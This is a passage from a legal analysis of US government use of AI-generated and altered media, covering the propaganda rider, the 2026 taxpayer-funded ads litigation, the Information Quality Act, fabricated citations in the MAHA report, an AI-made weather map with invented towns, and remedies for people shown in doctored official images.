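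The 2004 reasoning also seems to permit AI-generated B-roll. If Medicare sent newsrooms such clips of pensioners getting vaccinated, and identified itself to the newsrooms as the source, the clips should be allowed, as the original ones were. News programs could then show viewers patients who do not exist without the agency breaking the rider.

### Unlabelled images on official accounts

The White House published its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong under its own name, so there was no hidden source. The picture didn't obviously promote an agency's importance. The caption was politically hostile, but a federal arrest is an official function, so GAO would be unlikely to find the post purely partisan. The picture falsely showed her in tears, but that matters little under this rider because GAO does not use it to police accuracy. Most unlabelled synthetic images on official accounts fall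 outside the rider for the same reason.

The rider applies when an agency distributes its images through other people. An agency that paid influencers to post its AI-made pictures as their own would repeat the Armstrong Williams case. An agency that ran AI-generated citizens praising a new regulation would have a weaker defense than the EPA, which could say that real people had chosen to endorse its message.

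### What follows from a violation

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available. GAO reasons that Congress has made nothing available for prohibited propaganda, so any spending on it breaks this law too. The agency head must then report the violation to the President and Congress. The sums can be small. The department told GAO that the English Medicare stories had cost $33,250 and the Spanish video release $9,500. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime carrying up to two years in prison, but no conviction is known.

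An agency that disagrees with GAO may decline to treat its spending as a violation. GAO belongs to the legislative branch, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that its head, whom Congress can remove, may not exercise executive power. GAO's opinions are therefore advice to Congress, and executive officials look to the Justice Department for binding interpretations. Farsetta's *Medicare Refuses to Cap VNR Use* reports that Medicare's administrator, Mark McClellan, gave this reason for dismissing the 2004 finding and would not rule out further government-made news releases.

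The same thing happens outside publicity. In September 2026 President Trump cancelled $810 million in spending just before the financial year ended, a manoeuvre GAO had already called unlawful. GAO repeated its finding (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Trump's $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional*). GAO's opinions matter mainly when Congress acts on them, as it did in 2005.

### The advertisements of 2026

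Recent complaints have concerned partisanship more than hidden sources. During the October 2025 government shutdown, the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention carried a banner blaming a "Democrat-led government shutdown". Common Cause filed complaints and also asked GAO to investigate a State Department banner.

A larger dispute began in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections, when campaign-style advertisements praising Trump appeared on national television. Each ended with "Paid for by the U.S. Government". One reused a 2024 campaign clip in which Trump warned of a "final battle". The Department of Homeland Security paid for the advertisements through a $20 million contract. Mascaro and Swenson (2026) report in *Homeland Security taps $20M in taxpayer funds for pro-Trump ads* that two Democratic senators said the money was meant for Customs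 and Border Protection. The White House called the advertisements public service announcements.

The closing credit rules out covert propaganda, so the legal questions were about publicity, partisanship and the source of the money. Common Cause's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that, a day before the department signed the contract, the budget office shifted border security funds to an account for commemorative events, such as honouring fallen officers. Common Cause argues that this diversion alone is enough to win the case, and that the propaganda ban is a further ground. A judge could therefore rule against the government without defining propaganda.

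Two federal judges temporarily blocked the ads. Jennifer Rochon in New York ordered the administration to cancel its remaining television spots on October 11, according to CBS News' *Trump administration ordered to cancel taxpayer-funded TV ads* (2026). The government had not disputed at that stage that the ads were illegal, according to the Campaign Legal Center (2026), whose affiliate represents the plaintiffs. Hausmann's *Trump propaganda ads funded by taxpayers to stop, DHS says* (2026) reports that the department argued instead that the plaintiffs had no right to sue because they were not competing "in the same arena" as Trump.

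On October 30 Rochon ordered the government to take three more advertisements off its websites and social media accounts. *Taxpayer Funded Ads* (Henderson, 2026) reports that one promoted Trump's claim that every American would get $5,000 if Republicans kept Congress. A court can therefore order material removed from official accounts when the message is sufficiently partisan.

After the election both judges declined to extend the bans. News reports disagree about why Loren AliKhan, the judge in Washington, refused the Democratic National Committee. An Associated Press story published by KSL, *Judge declines to issue a ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads*, reported that the party had not shown it was likely to win. But Henderson reports a footnote stating that nothing in the ruling should cast doubt on the party's likelihood of success. Dixon (2026), in *Democrats Lose Bid to Block Taxpayer-Funded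 Pro-Trump Ads*, also describes a ruling about harm, which better fits AliKhan's quoted reasoning that the elections "have come and gone". The lawsuit continues, and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, has referred the advertisements to GAO.

These orders show that a court can do what GAO can't, but only if the spending harms the plaintiff and a ban would still prevent harm. In *The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"*, Bauer (2026) predicted in September that any consequences "will likely depend on Congress".

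### The Hatch Act

The Hatch Act of 1939 restricts the political conduct of federal employees, whereas the propaganda rider restricts spending. Employees may not use their official authority to affect an election. While on duty or in a federal building, most also may not engage in political activity, meaning activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, partisan candidate or partisan group. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates alleged violations, and penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal. The act exempts the President and Vice President, and the President decides on discipline for most senior Senate-confirmed appointees.

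The two laws can apply to the same post. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) lists the Hatch Act among the plaintiffs' arguments over the Trump advertisements. But often only one law applies. A press officer who uses an agency account to post an AI video mocking a Senate candidate probably violates the Hatch Act, even if the video carries an AI label and the agency's name. The Medicare reports hid their source but didn't ask anyone to support a party or candidate. The picture of Levy Armstrong, a protester, not a candidate, falls outside the Hatch Act unless someone can show that officials meant it to influence an election.

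### Non-partisan communication elsewhere

British, Canadian and Australian standards for the content of official messages are closer to Germany's duty of neutrality than to the American rider. British government guidance requires communications to be objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical, and not liable to be misrepresented as party political. The Local Government Act 1986 forbids councils to publish material that appears designed to affect public support for a political party. Ministers' special advisers may make political arguments that ordinary civil servants may not.

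Canada's federal communications policy bars party slogans and images from official communications, and ministers' names, voices and faces from government advertising. An outside body reviews large campaigns against these criteria before they run. The Trump advertisements would fail this review because the President is their main subject.

Australia's guidelines forbid government campaigns from naming the governing party or attacking or scorning opponents' views, and require them to present facts accurately. An independent committee advises on campaigns costing more than A$250,000. These checks come before publication, an advantage over a GAO opinion that arrives months later. But they focus on paid advertising, and a ministry can post an AI-made meme on its own account without buying advertising.

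## Accuracy duties for official information

An agency can publish a false picture without breaking the propaganda rider if it signs the message. Accuracy falls under a different law, the Information Quality Act, a short provision that Congress put into a spending bill in December 2000. The Act sets no standard of accuracy itself. It requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to write guidelines, and requires each agency to write its own and let "affected persons" seek corrections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Information Quality Act*, the statute has so little detail that OMB's interpretation largely determines how it works.

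### Utility, objectivity and integrity

OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) divide quality into three parts.

- Utility is how useful the information is to the people meant to use it, including the public.
- Objectivity means that the information is accurate, reliable and unbiased, and that the agency presents it clearly, completely and in context.
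- Integrity is security: protection against unauthorised access or revision.

OMB uses "integrity" in a narrow sense, to mean that information is protected from unauthorized changes. A hacker who changes a dosage table on a health agency's website compromises its integrity. If a press officer with authority to post adds tears to an arrest photograph, the picture fails OMB's objectivity standard but not its integrity standard, however dishonest the edit.

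Agencies must review information before they publish it and be able to substantiate it afterwards. Stricter rules apply to scientific, financial or statistical information that OMB calls "influential", meaning that an agency can reasonably expect it to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. The agency must disclose its data sources and methods in enough detail for a qualified outsider to redo the analysis. Independent peer review creates a presumption that the information is objective, which a critic can rebut. Agencies may also waive the standards temporarily in an emergency. This makes sense when a warning has to go out in minutes, but it relaxes the rules for the messages in which errors do the most harm.

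Agencies had often taken a year or more to answer correction requests, so OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2019) set a limit of 120 days unless the requester agrees to more time. A footnote applies the guidelines to current and future forms of AI "if they are used to create information disseminated by the Federal government", so an agency can't excuse an error by saying that software made it.

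The 2002 guidelines and the 2019 memorandum still apply. OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), which answers agencies' questions, changed no requirements but stressed how much discretion agencies have. In February 2026 the House passed a bill to update the guidelines, and it went to a Senate committee. The vote was 362 to 1, according to The Lobby's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (2025), covers influential information that agencies use for rules and guidance, or to explain them to the public, so it would have little effect on an ordinary post.

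### The 2025 order on scientific standards

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (White House, 2025) added a second set of duties on May 23, 2025. Federal employees must communicate scientific information in line with the underlying analysis and state how uncertain it is. The order copies OMB's broad list of forms, so scientific information can be a graphic, a map or a video as well as text. Each agency must have a process, consistent with the Information Quality Act, for correcting violations.

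The order's exceptions matter more for synthetic media. The order does not cover the non-scientific aspects of agency decisions, and nobody outside government can enforce it. It applies to homeland security functions only to the extent the agency head chooses, so the department that publishes pictures of immigration arrests also decides how far the order applies to them.

The White House science office issued guidance on the "Gold Standard Science" executive order on June 23, 2025, according to AERA's *OSTP Issues Guidance for Implementing “Gold Standard Science” Executive Order* (2025). Nine agencies have since published plans that mostly reinforce existing policies, according to WashU Libraries' *Federal Agencies Respond to “Gold Standard Science” Executive Order*. Critics say the order weakens the rules despite its strict language. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Not So Happy Anniversary*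 says the order returned agencies to their scientific integrity policies of January 2021 and set no deadline for new ones. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, argue that agencies have cited the order to justify taking scientific information offline. Both critiques come from organisations that oppose the administration's science policy, but the risk exists under any administration, because officials with the power to correct information can also use it to remove information they dislike.

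### Which posts the Act covers

OMB's definition of information seems to cover almost any AI-generated post. It includes any "representation of knowledge such as facts or data", whether in words, numbers, pictures, maps or sound. It also includes outsiders' material if the agency publishes it in a way that suggests agreement. If an agency reposts a supporter's AI-generated chart of crime figures in that way, the accuracy duties apply to the chart.

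The exclusions narrow these duties considerably. OMB excludes opinions, but only where the presentation makes clear that the audience is getting someone's opinion "rather than fact or the agency's views". An agency can't avoid the duties by calling its own position an opinion, and an unlabelled realistic photograph doesn't qualify either, because the audience has no sign that it is opinion.

OMB also excludes press releases, which is far more useful to a press office. In *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015), a former drug company executive wanted the department to correct a press release about his fraud conviction. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Act did not apply. OMB wrote the exclusion before social media existed, so it is unclear whether a post on X counts as a press release. A post resembles a release because a press office writes it to announce something.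 But OMB expressly covers web pages, and some agencies use posts to give the public the information itself. The better reading is that coverage depends on what the post does. A post that announces an arrest is close to a press release. A forecast map is the weather service's product, and it should stay covered when the service posts it on X. Some agencies already exempt only releases that announce information published elsewhere, which removes the incentive to put doubtful claims in a press release.

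It is also unclear whether the Act covers the White House itself. The Act applies to agencies as the Paperwork Reduction Act defines them, and that definition names the Executive Office of the President. The White House science office (OSTP), which is part of the Executive Office, has issued its own *Final Guidelines for Ensuring the Quality of Disseminated Information*. But the Supreme Court held in 1980 that similar wording in the Freedom of Information Act excludes the president's immediate staff. The White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong therefore probably falls outside the Act for this reason too, even though it clearly fails the objectivity standard. In Germany, the duty of factual soundness would apply to a ministry whatever the format.

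### When a picture states a fact

The guidelines contain no test for deciding when a picture is a "representation of knowledge". Still, the concern with context and with the public's use of information suggests that a picture qualifies if a reasonable viewer would take from it a specific belief about the world, on a matter the agency is telling them about.

An AI-generated picture of a family on a poster with the words "Get your flu shot" doesn't misinform anyone, because the agency isn't making a claim about a particular family. If the agency captioned the same picture "The Garcias of Tucson, vaccinated last week", it would be publishing a false statement.

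An image's realism is not a reliable guide to whether it will mislead people. Parents will copy a cartoon that shows how to fit a child's car seat, so if the strap runs the wrong way, the cartoon gives false information. A photorealistic picture of a cracked reservoir bed is harmless in a general leaflet about droughts, but in a bulletin about one county's water supply it could lead residents to think it shows their reservoir. Adding the word "illustration" to the caption would be enough to prevent this.

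The Levy Armstrong picture fails this test because it accompanied the announcement of a real arrest and purported to show how a named woman had behaved.

### The health report

On May 22, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic illness in children, produced by a presidential commission he chaired. Kennedy said the report used "gold-standard" science, and it cited more than 500 studies and other sources.

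A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of those sources did not appear to exist. The reporters used ordinary methods. They wrote to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of a study on adolescent anxiety, and she replied that it was "not a real paper". They checked the contents pages of the journals cited for two studies of drug advertising and found neither study. They searched for the title of a paper on asthma drugs, and Google returned only the report itself. Harold Farber, the lung specialist listed as the paper's first author, denied writing it.

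Other papers were real, but the commission misread them. It cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine, but the review did not study therapy. It also cited a paper about college students as evidence of how screens affect children's sleep.

Counts differ slightly. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) classed four of the seven citations as non-existent and three as misdescribed. The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* says the New York Times then found two more non-existent papers and the Washington Post found 21 dead links. Some links contained the string "oaicite", which ChatGPT users had reported seeing in its output, so someone very likely used a chatbot for at least some of the references, though this doesn't show who drafted the text. When asked whether AI was used, the White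 House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred the question to the health department.

Leavitt blamed "formatting issues". The White House replaced all seven sources within a day, and at least 18 citations had changed by the time NOTUS compared the versions. Some of the corrections were also wrong. The new version replaced the misread review on therapy with an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who pointed out that it covered adults, not children. Earlier that week, the White House had marked its corrections inside the citations. After reporters found more errors, it stopped marking corrections and deleted the earlier notes. Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, said the report "cannot be used for any policymaking", as the Daily Herald reported.

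The report had claimed that 20–25% of adolescents had symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% had symptoms of depression, citing the paper that Keyes never wrote. The new version cites a genuine publication by the health research group KFF, which gives 21% and 17%. The claim was roughly right, but the commission had no evidence for it when it published the report. That fails the guidelines, which require an agency to be able to substantiate what it says.

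### How a correction request would have gone

Nobody is known to have filed a correction request over the report, but Farber's case shows how one would have worked. The original said that "an estimated 25-40% of mild cases" of asthma were overprescribed drugs. The revised version replaced the figure with "evidence of overprescription" and cited Farber's real study, which covered a single Medicaid programme in Texas between 2011 and 2015. Farber objects to using it to describe the whole country.

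Suppose Farber had written to the health department on Friday, May 30, 2025. The department would first have decided whether the request was its responsibility, and it could have answered that the report belonged to a presidential commission. But the guidelines also cover outside material that a department appears to agree with. Farber could have replied that the department appeared to agree with the report, because the health secretary chaired the commission and the department's spokesperson was defending the contents.

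Farber's request would then have had to concern statements of fact, errors in attribution or faulty data, because OMB does not allow requests over policy. Farber could have asked the department to state that the study covers one programme in one state, but a request to withdraw the claim that American children take too much medicine would have failed. Farber could also have argued that the information was influential, since the commission presented its report as the foundation for new health policy, and that the department therefore owed readers a full account of its sources and methods.

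The department would have had until September 27 to reply, and it would have had to answer each point about data quality and show OMB a draft first. The commission had scheduled its policy strategy for August, so the reply could have come too late to inform it.

Even a successful request might have changed little, because OMB lets the agency decide how much correction is appropriate. A typical remedy is an errata sheet, which lists the errors and explains whether they affect the conclusions. The department could also have refused, on the ground that a study from Texas is "evidence". Farber could then have appealed, and OMB's 2019 rules would have required officials who had no part in the first reply to decide the appeal. The process allows no further appeal.

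The press was much faster than this. NOTUS published on a Thursday, and the asthma figure was soon gone. But the formal process would have produced a written explanation of what had been wrong, which the overnight edits did not provide.

### The weather map

In January 2026 the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, that included two places that do not exist, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen's Washington Post story, *‘Whata Bod’*, reported that the map had other misspelt and misplaced names, and that the agency confirmed the link to generative AI.

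A spokeswoman, Erica Grow Cei, said the office had used AI to make the base map, the background on which forecasters display their data, and had "quickly corrected" it. The forecast was for a Saturday, and the office removed it on the Monday, the day the Post asked about it. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* reported that the replacement also looked AI-made but had fewer errors. On November 25, 2025, the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast with misspelt place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, though the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

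The service did not ban generative AI for public material, but did not commonly use it. John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, said that its policy is to label experimental products, and he thought the missing label was an oversight. A label would have warned readers that the map was experimental, but it would not have told people on Camas Prairie which way the wind would blow.

Nothing suggests that the forecast itself was wrong. The service's forecasting models, some of which also use AI, are separate from the software that drew the map. But a correct probability is useless when it is attached to a town that doesn't exist, so the map fails on utility as well as objectivity.

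A correction request would be pointless here. NIST (2019), a standards agency that is part of the Commerce Department, like the weather service, adopted the 120-day limit for responding to such requests, and a wind forecast is out of date in a day or two. OMB notes that agencies need not correct forecasts in the light of later data. That allowance is sensible when a storm changes course, but it doesn't excuse an invented town. For short-lived posts, only a check before publication can work.

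### Why courts stay out

Two appeals court decisions explain why a dissatisfied requester can rarely sue. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt industry association and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged federal health statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, and demanded the data behind them. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the case. It reasoned that Congress had instructed OMB and the agencies but had given outsiders no legal right to accurate information, so the plaintiffs had suffered no injury that a court could remedy.

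In *Prime Time International v. Vilsack* (2010), the D.C. Circuit also rejected a claim under the Act, but for a narrower reason. A cigar company disputed the Agriculture Department's calculation of what it owed towards payments to tobacco farmers, and sued partly over how the department handled its correction request. The court held that the calculation was an adjudication, which OMB's guidelines exclude. It did not decide whether the Act ever creates enforceable rights, so there is still a small chance that a claim under the Act could succeed there.

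There is a reasonable case for keeping judges out of these disputes. A right to sue over every disputed sentence would mostly serve industries with money for lawyers, as the salt case illustrates. But without that right, an agency can ignore a justified request for correction from someone with no other leverage.

Courts can intervene once an agency acts on bad information. A judge can set aside a regulation that rests on an invented study or any other irrational basis. The White House order cites a case in which the D.C. Circuit overturned a fisheries opinion based on a worst-case projection for right whales. The health report did not change anyone's legal rights when it came out, so there was no comparable decision for a court to review.

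That leaves political pressure and publicity as ways to enforce accuracy. Lynch (2025), a Democrat writing for the House oversight committee's minority, demanded all drafts of the health report and a detailed account of how AI was used, and the House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) asked for an explanation of the errors. A congressional minority can't compel an answer. Reporters were more effective, but they chose a famous report with a famous chairman, and less prominent documents may not get the same scrutiny.

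Less prominent errors often last. Freilich and Price (2026) show in *Uncorrected* that official mistakes in flood maps, criminal records and patents frequently survive even when widely known, partly because the legal system relies too much on self-interested people to correct them. The Act has the same weakness. Farber had a professional reputation to protect, but nobody has much reason to seek a correction of an error like Whata Bod.

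### How generated errors pass clearance

Before an agency publishes something, a lawyer usually checks it for legal risk, a policy official checks that it matches the agency's position, and an editor corrects the style. Few of these reviewers open the sources. This worked well enough while errors tended to be visible in the text, since a writer who invented a reference usually got the format wrong too, and a careless draft had other obvious mistakes.

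In generated text, polish is no longer a sign of care. Tuquero found that the fake references in the health report were correctly formatted, named respected journals and carried plausible digital identifiers. Several also named real researchers working on roughly the right subject. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told Tuquero that models are especially likely to invent a reference "if prompted to support a specific point", and people using a model to write a report that defends a conclusion will give it many such prompts. Models that can search the web now look up papers before citing them, which should make invented references rarer. Searching does less to prevent citations of real papers that don't support the claim, and the corrected health report had several of those.

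AI-generated images can be wrong in a related way. Ordinary mapping software takes town names from a database, so a forecaster has no reason to check them. An image generator draws the letters along with the rivers and roads, and can get any of them wrong. The forecaster in Missoula probably checked the wind figures, where mistakes usually occur, but not the background, which had always been right before. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell, told Mellen that people without training to check names and logos are "not going to realize" they are making a mistake.

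Substantive checking means comparing the content with something outside the document. For a reference, the checker searches for the title, follows the identifier and looks up the journal issue, any of which would have exposed the Keyes paper. The checker then reads enough of the study to see whom it covered, when, and whether it measured what the sentence claims. For a map, the checker compares every name with an official list or, better, puts the forecast on a verified base map that the generator cannot alter. For a realistic picture of an event, someone has to find the original photograph or a witness. The Pentagon's review questions and the EU's idea of human review both aim at this kind of examination, and a signed clearance form does not prove that it took place.

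Checking 500 references at ten minutes each would take one person about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Confirming only that each paper exists, at two minutes each, would take about 17 hours. OMB's principle of fitness for purpose, which demands higher quality for higher-impact uses, helps to decide which documents need the full check. A national report on children's health clearly does. A local wind map doesn't need two weeks of checking, but a forecaster who knew the area could have reviewed its town names in a minute.

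## People shown in altered official images

The accuracy rules protect the public as readers. Someone whose own face an official account has falsified will also want other remedies, such as removal of the picture, compensation or, if charged with a crime, jurors who have not already made up their minds. Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?* raised the question of a lawsuit within days of the White House post about Nekima Levy Armstrong. Congress has barred the most obvious claim against federal officials, defamation. The Privacy Act may offer another, but apparently no court has applied it to an altered photograph. Criminal courts have done the most so far to protect people shown in official images, although their rulings concern genuine photographs.

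### Defamation

A defamation plaintiff in Minnesota, where agents arrested Levy Armstrong, must prove that someone made a false statement about them to others and that the statement tends to harm their reputation. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Levy Armstrong, a civil rights leader, would probably count as a public figure on the subject of the protest.

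The actual malice requirement defeats most defamation claims by public figures, but it is unusually easy to meet when an image was deliberately altered, because someone who adds tears to a photograph knows that the original showed none. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that changing a person's words is not a knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters their meaning. If courts apply the same test to pictures, adding tears to a calm face should count as a material change.

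Damage to reputation would be harder to show. Crying is not disgraceful, so Levy Armstrong would have to argue that the picture made a protest leader look broken or sorry. The caption about "orchestrating church riots" may be a stronger basis for a claim because it accuses her of a crime, but the government would answer that it loosely describes what prosecutors allege. The White House could also call the whole post a joke, since *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) protects parody that no reasonable reader would take as fact. That defence would probably fail for the arrest photograph but work for a picture described by Common Dreams, in which the White House made Representative Jimmy Gomez's congressional portrait weep and called him "Cryin' Jimmy".

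Many states also let people sue for false light, a highly offensive and misleading portrayal, even if it does not damage their reputation. This claim would suit this picture better, but the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to adopt it in *Lake v. Wal-Mart* (1998).

Even a valid libel claim would fail against a federal official who was acting within the scope of employment. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the Attorney General can certify that the official was doing so, and the United States then replaces the official as defendant. The case continues under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for many wrongs by its employees but excludes libel, slander, misrepresentation and deceit, so the court has to dismiss it. In 1974 Congress allowed suits over false arrest and some other abuses by federal law enforcement officers, but not over libel.

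A plaintiff may ask a judge to review the certification, but courts interpret "scope of employment" broadly. In *Council on American Islamic Relations v. Ballenger* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that a congressman was acting within the scope of his job when he linked the group to Hezbollah while explaining his marital separation to a reporter. A press officer posting on an official account is much more clearly doing their job. A White House spokesperson also told NOTUS that the account posts memes to communicate "our message," which is good evidence that making them is official work.

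Only Congress can close this gap in victims' ability to sue. The gap doesn't cover posts that an official makes as a private person, so the dispute over whether Trump's Truth Social posts are official or personal affects whether their victims can sue. In 2024 a jury awarded the writer E. Jean Carroll $83.3 million over statements Trump had made as president in 2019, after the Justice Department stopped arguing that they were part of his job. The Westfall Act also doesn't protect state and city officials, though state law often gives them some immunity.

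### Due process

The closest precedent for an official picture that shames someone is a flyer that police chiefs in the Louisville area sent to about 800 shopkeepers in 1972. It showed the names and photographs of "active shoplifters", including Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had been arrested but not convicted. A judge dismissed the charge soon afterwards. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the flyer did not violate due process, because reputation alone is neither "liberty" nor "property".

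The majority pointed out that Davis could still sue for defamation under state law. Someone defamed by a federal press office can't, because the Westfall Act takes away the state claim too.

*Paul* still allows a "stigma-plus" claim, in which the plaintiff must show that officials publicly made a false and damaging statement and also took away a right or legal status. The majority's example was *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices forbidding liquor stores to sell alcohol to a woman he considered an excessive drinker. A teacher might have such a claim if a public school dismissed them and published an AI-made picture of them drunk in class. The usual remedy is a hearing at which the person can clear their name.

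Levy Armstrong lost her liberty for a time, but agents had arrested her on a criminal complaint before the White House posted the picture. A court would probably find that the picture itself harmed only her reputation.

A retaliation claim would face a further obstacle because the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot get damages from federal officers for First Amendment retaliation. A civil rights statute still allows such suits against state officials. Whether a judge could order the White House to take the picture down is untested, but the October 2026 order removing partisan advertisements from government accounts suggests that courts have some power over official posts.

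### Whether an altered photograph is a record

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires a federal agency to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a record about a citizen or permanent resident is accurate, complete, timely and relevant for the agency's purposes before releasing it to anyone outside the federal agencies. Releases under the Freedom of Information Act are exempt. Law enforcement agencies can exempt their files from much of the Privacy Act, but not from this duty.

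The Privacy Act defines a record as any item of information about an individual that an agency maintains and that contains a name or other identifying particular, "such as a finger or voice print or a photograph". The original arrest photograph easily qualifies. If Homeland Security had added the tears itself, the government could argue that the altered version does not qualify, because a press officer created it for publication and it was never part of anyone's file.

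The better reading is probably that it does qualify. The Act defines "maintain" to include using and disseminating, so an agency that publishes an item of information about a person also maintains it. The government's reading would also mean that an agency could breach the Act if a clerk carelessly released a wrong date of birth, but not if one deliberately falsified a face, which would be an odd result. But this argument rests on the statute's wording, and a judge might conclude that Congress in 1974 was thinking of files, not publicity.

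To win damages under the Privacy Act, a plaintiff must prove, among other things, that the agency acted intentionally or willfully and that the release had an adverse effect on them. An official who edits tears onto someone's face will have difficulty claiming it was an accident. But in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court limited damages to financial loss. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had sued after one agency told another of his HIV status, and he could recover nothing for humiliation and distress. The Act's minimum award of $1,000 goes only to people who first prove some actual damages. A consultant who lost a contract because of an altered image could recover that money, but most victims of a degrading image suffer emotional harm, which the Act does not compensate.

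The Privacy Act does not apply to the White House's own post of the altered picture. In *Wilson v. Libby* (2008), which Valerie Plame Wilson brought after Bush administration officials revealed to reporters that she worked for the CIA, the D.C. Circuit held that the Act does not cover the offices of the President and Vice President. A department that copied the picture onto its own account would not have that defence.

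### Posts about people awaiting trial

People facing charges have more ways to object, because the court that tries them can act on the government's behaviour. Justice Department regulations bar its staff from releasing information to influence a trial and from offering opinions on a defendant's guilt. Staff also should not release photographs of a defendant unless doing so serves a law enforcement function. The American Bar Association's model conduct rules, which most states have adopted in some form, forbid lawyers in a case to make public statements that are substantially likely to prejudice it. Prosecutors must also take reasonable care to prevent the people assisting them from making such statements.

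Anna Bower, an editor at the legal site Lawfare, suggested that the altered picture could count as a "prejudicial extrajudicial statement", according to Common Dreams. However, White House press officers are not Justice Department staff and are not usually lawyers in the case, so a defendant would have to make the untested argument that they were assisting the prosecutors.

The rules apply more strongly when the department itself publishes the pictures. On January 28, 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced on X the arrest of "16 Minnesota rioters" for allegedly assaulting federal officers, then posted their names and several photographs. Judges in Minnesota have since ruled differently in the cases of people on that list.

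Joshua Doyle asked for an order that would stop further statements about him and make Bondi delete the posts. Magistrate Judge Elsa Bullard refused in May, in a ruling reproduced in *Court Refuses to Order Pam Bondi to Delete Tweeted Booking Photos* (Volokh, 2026). Bullard accepted that defendants have some privacy interest in booking photographs but held that this alone did not justify silencing the government. She found that two posts fell far short of a prolonged media campaign and that careful jury selection could deal with any prejudice. She also said that deleting the originals would not help if other people had already reposted them.

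Prosecutors charged Nasra Ahmed with assaulting immigration officers, alleging that she spat on one of them, and the court sealed the case. The first post in Bondi's thread went up at 12:53 p.m., about an hour before the court unsealed the case, and the thread drew more than 3.3 million views. That afternoon Homeland Security posted Ahmed's photograph with the words "ARRESTED: ASSAULT, SPITTING ON OFFICER". In May the prosecutors missed a deadline for handing over evidence. When the judge demanded an explanation, they instead asked to drop the case in a way that would let them charge her again.

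Judge John Tunheim permanently dismissed the case for three reasons, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Dismissing Case with Prejudice* (2026). The prosecutors had not said why they wanted to drop the charge, they appeared to be evading the order about evidence, and the government's early conduct suggested harassment. On the last point, Tunheim stressed the breach of the sealing order, found that the posts had probably also violated Justice Department policy, and wrote that the government had undermined the presumption of innocence.

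The decision shows that a judge may treat official posts as evidence of the government's motives, and a falsified picture would be stronger evidence than a real one. It does not establish that a prejudicial post alone is enough to end a prosecution, because Ahmed's photograph was one part of a larger pattern and the prosecutors were already dropping the case.

Alice Valentine, another defendant on Bondi's list, argued that the posts helped make the government's conduct "outrageous". This due process claim succeeds only if the conduct shocks the court's conscience. According to *Ms. Valentine's Motion to Dismiss for Outrageous Government Conduct* (McDowell, 2026), Bondi had shown her in ankle shackles. The motion relied mainly on violence by the arresting agents. A month later the court let the government drop the case while remaining free to bring the charge again.

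Courts can also apply their limits on public statements to officials other than prosecutors. Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador and later prosecuted in Tennessee, objected to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's statements about him. The defence's *Motion to Ensure Compliance with Local Criminal Rule 2.01* (2025) asked the judge to confirm that the court's limits also bound Noem's department. In its *Notice Regarding Defendant's Motion for Gag Order*, the U.S. Attorney's Office objected that the defence was trying to police officials' speech. Judge Waverly Crenshaw held that the rule already covered employees of both the Justice Department and Homeland Security. Applying such a rule to the White House would go further than this ruling.

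### The filings in Levy Armstrong's case

Jordan Kushner, the lawyer for Levy Armstrong and Ahmed, first used the altered picture in a dispute about Levy Armstrong's release conditions. The New Republic reported that in early February 2026 Kushner asked the court in a filing to relax them, citing the picture as evidence of "nakedly obvious bad faith". The conditions limited her travel and barred her from having a gun at home, which Kushner said also deprived her husband of his right to own one. Co-defendants released on January 30 had no such restrictions, and Kushner suggested that the government's behaviour in between had influenced the court. Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake* reports that Kushner also accused the Justice Department in the filing of treating her mugshot as a "trophy".

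The defendants filed their larger challenges on August 31. *United States v. Levy-Armstrong et al*, a docket published by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, lists joint motions to dismiss for vindictive and selective prosecution and for outrageous government misconduct. The government opposed both in October. It isn't clear from the motions' titles how much the defendants rely on the picture. It is most relevant to vindictiveness, for which they must show that prosecutors charged them to punish the exercise of a legal right. The picture is good evidence of hostility among White House press staff, but the defence would still have to connect it to the people who made the charging decision.

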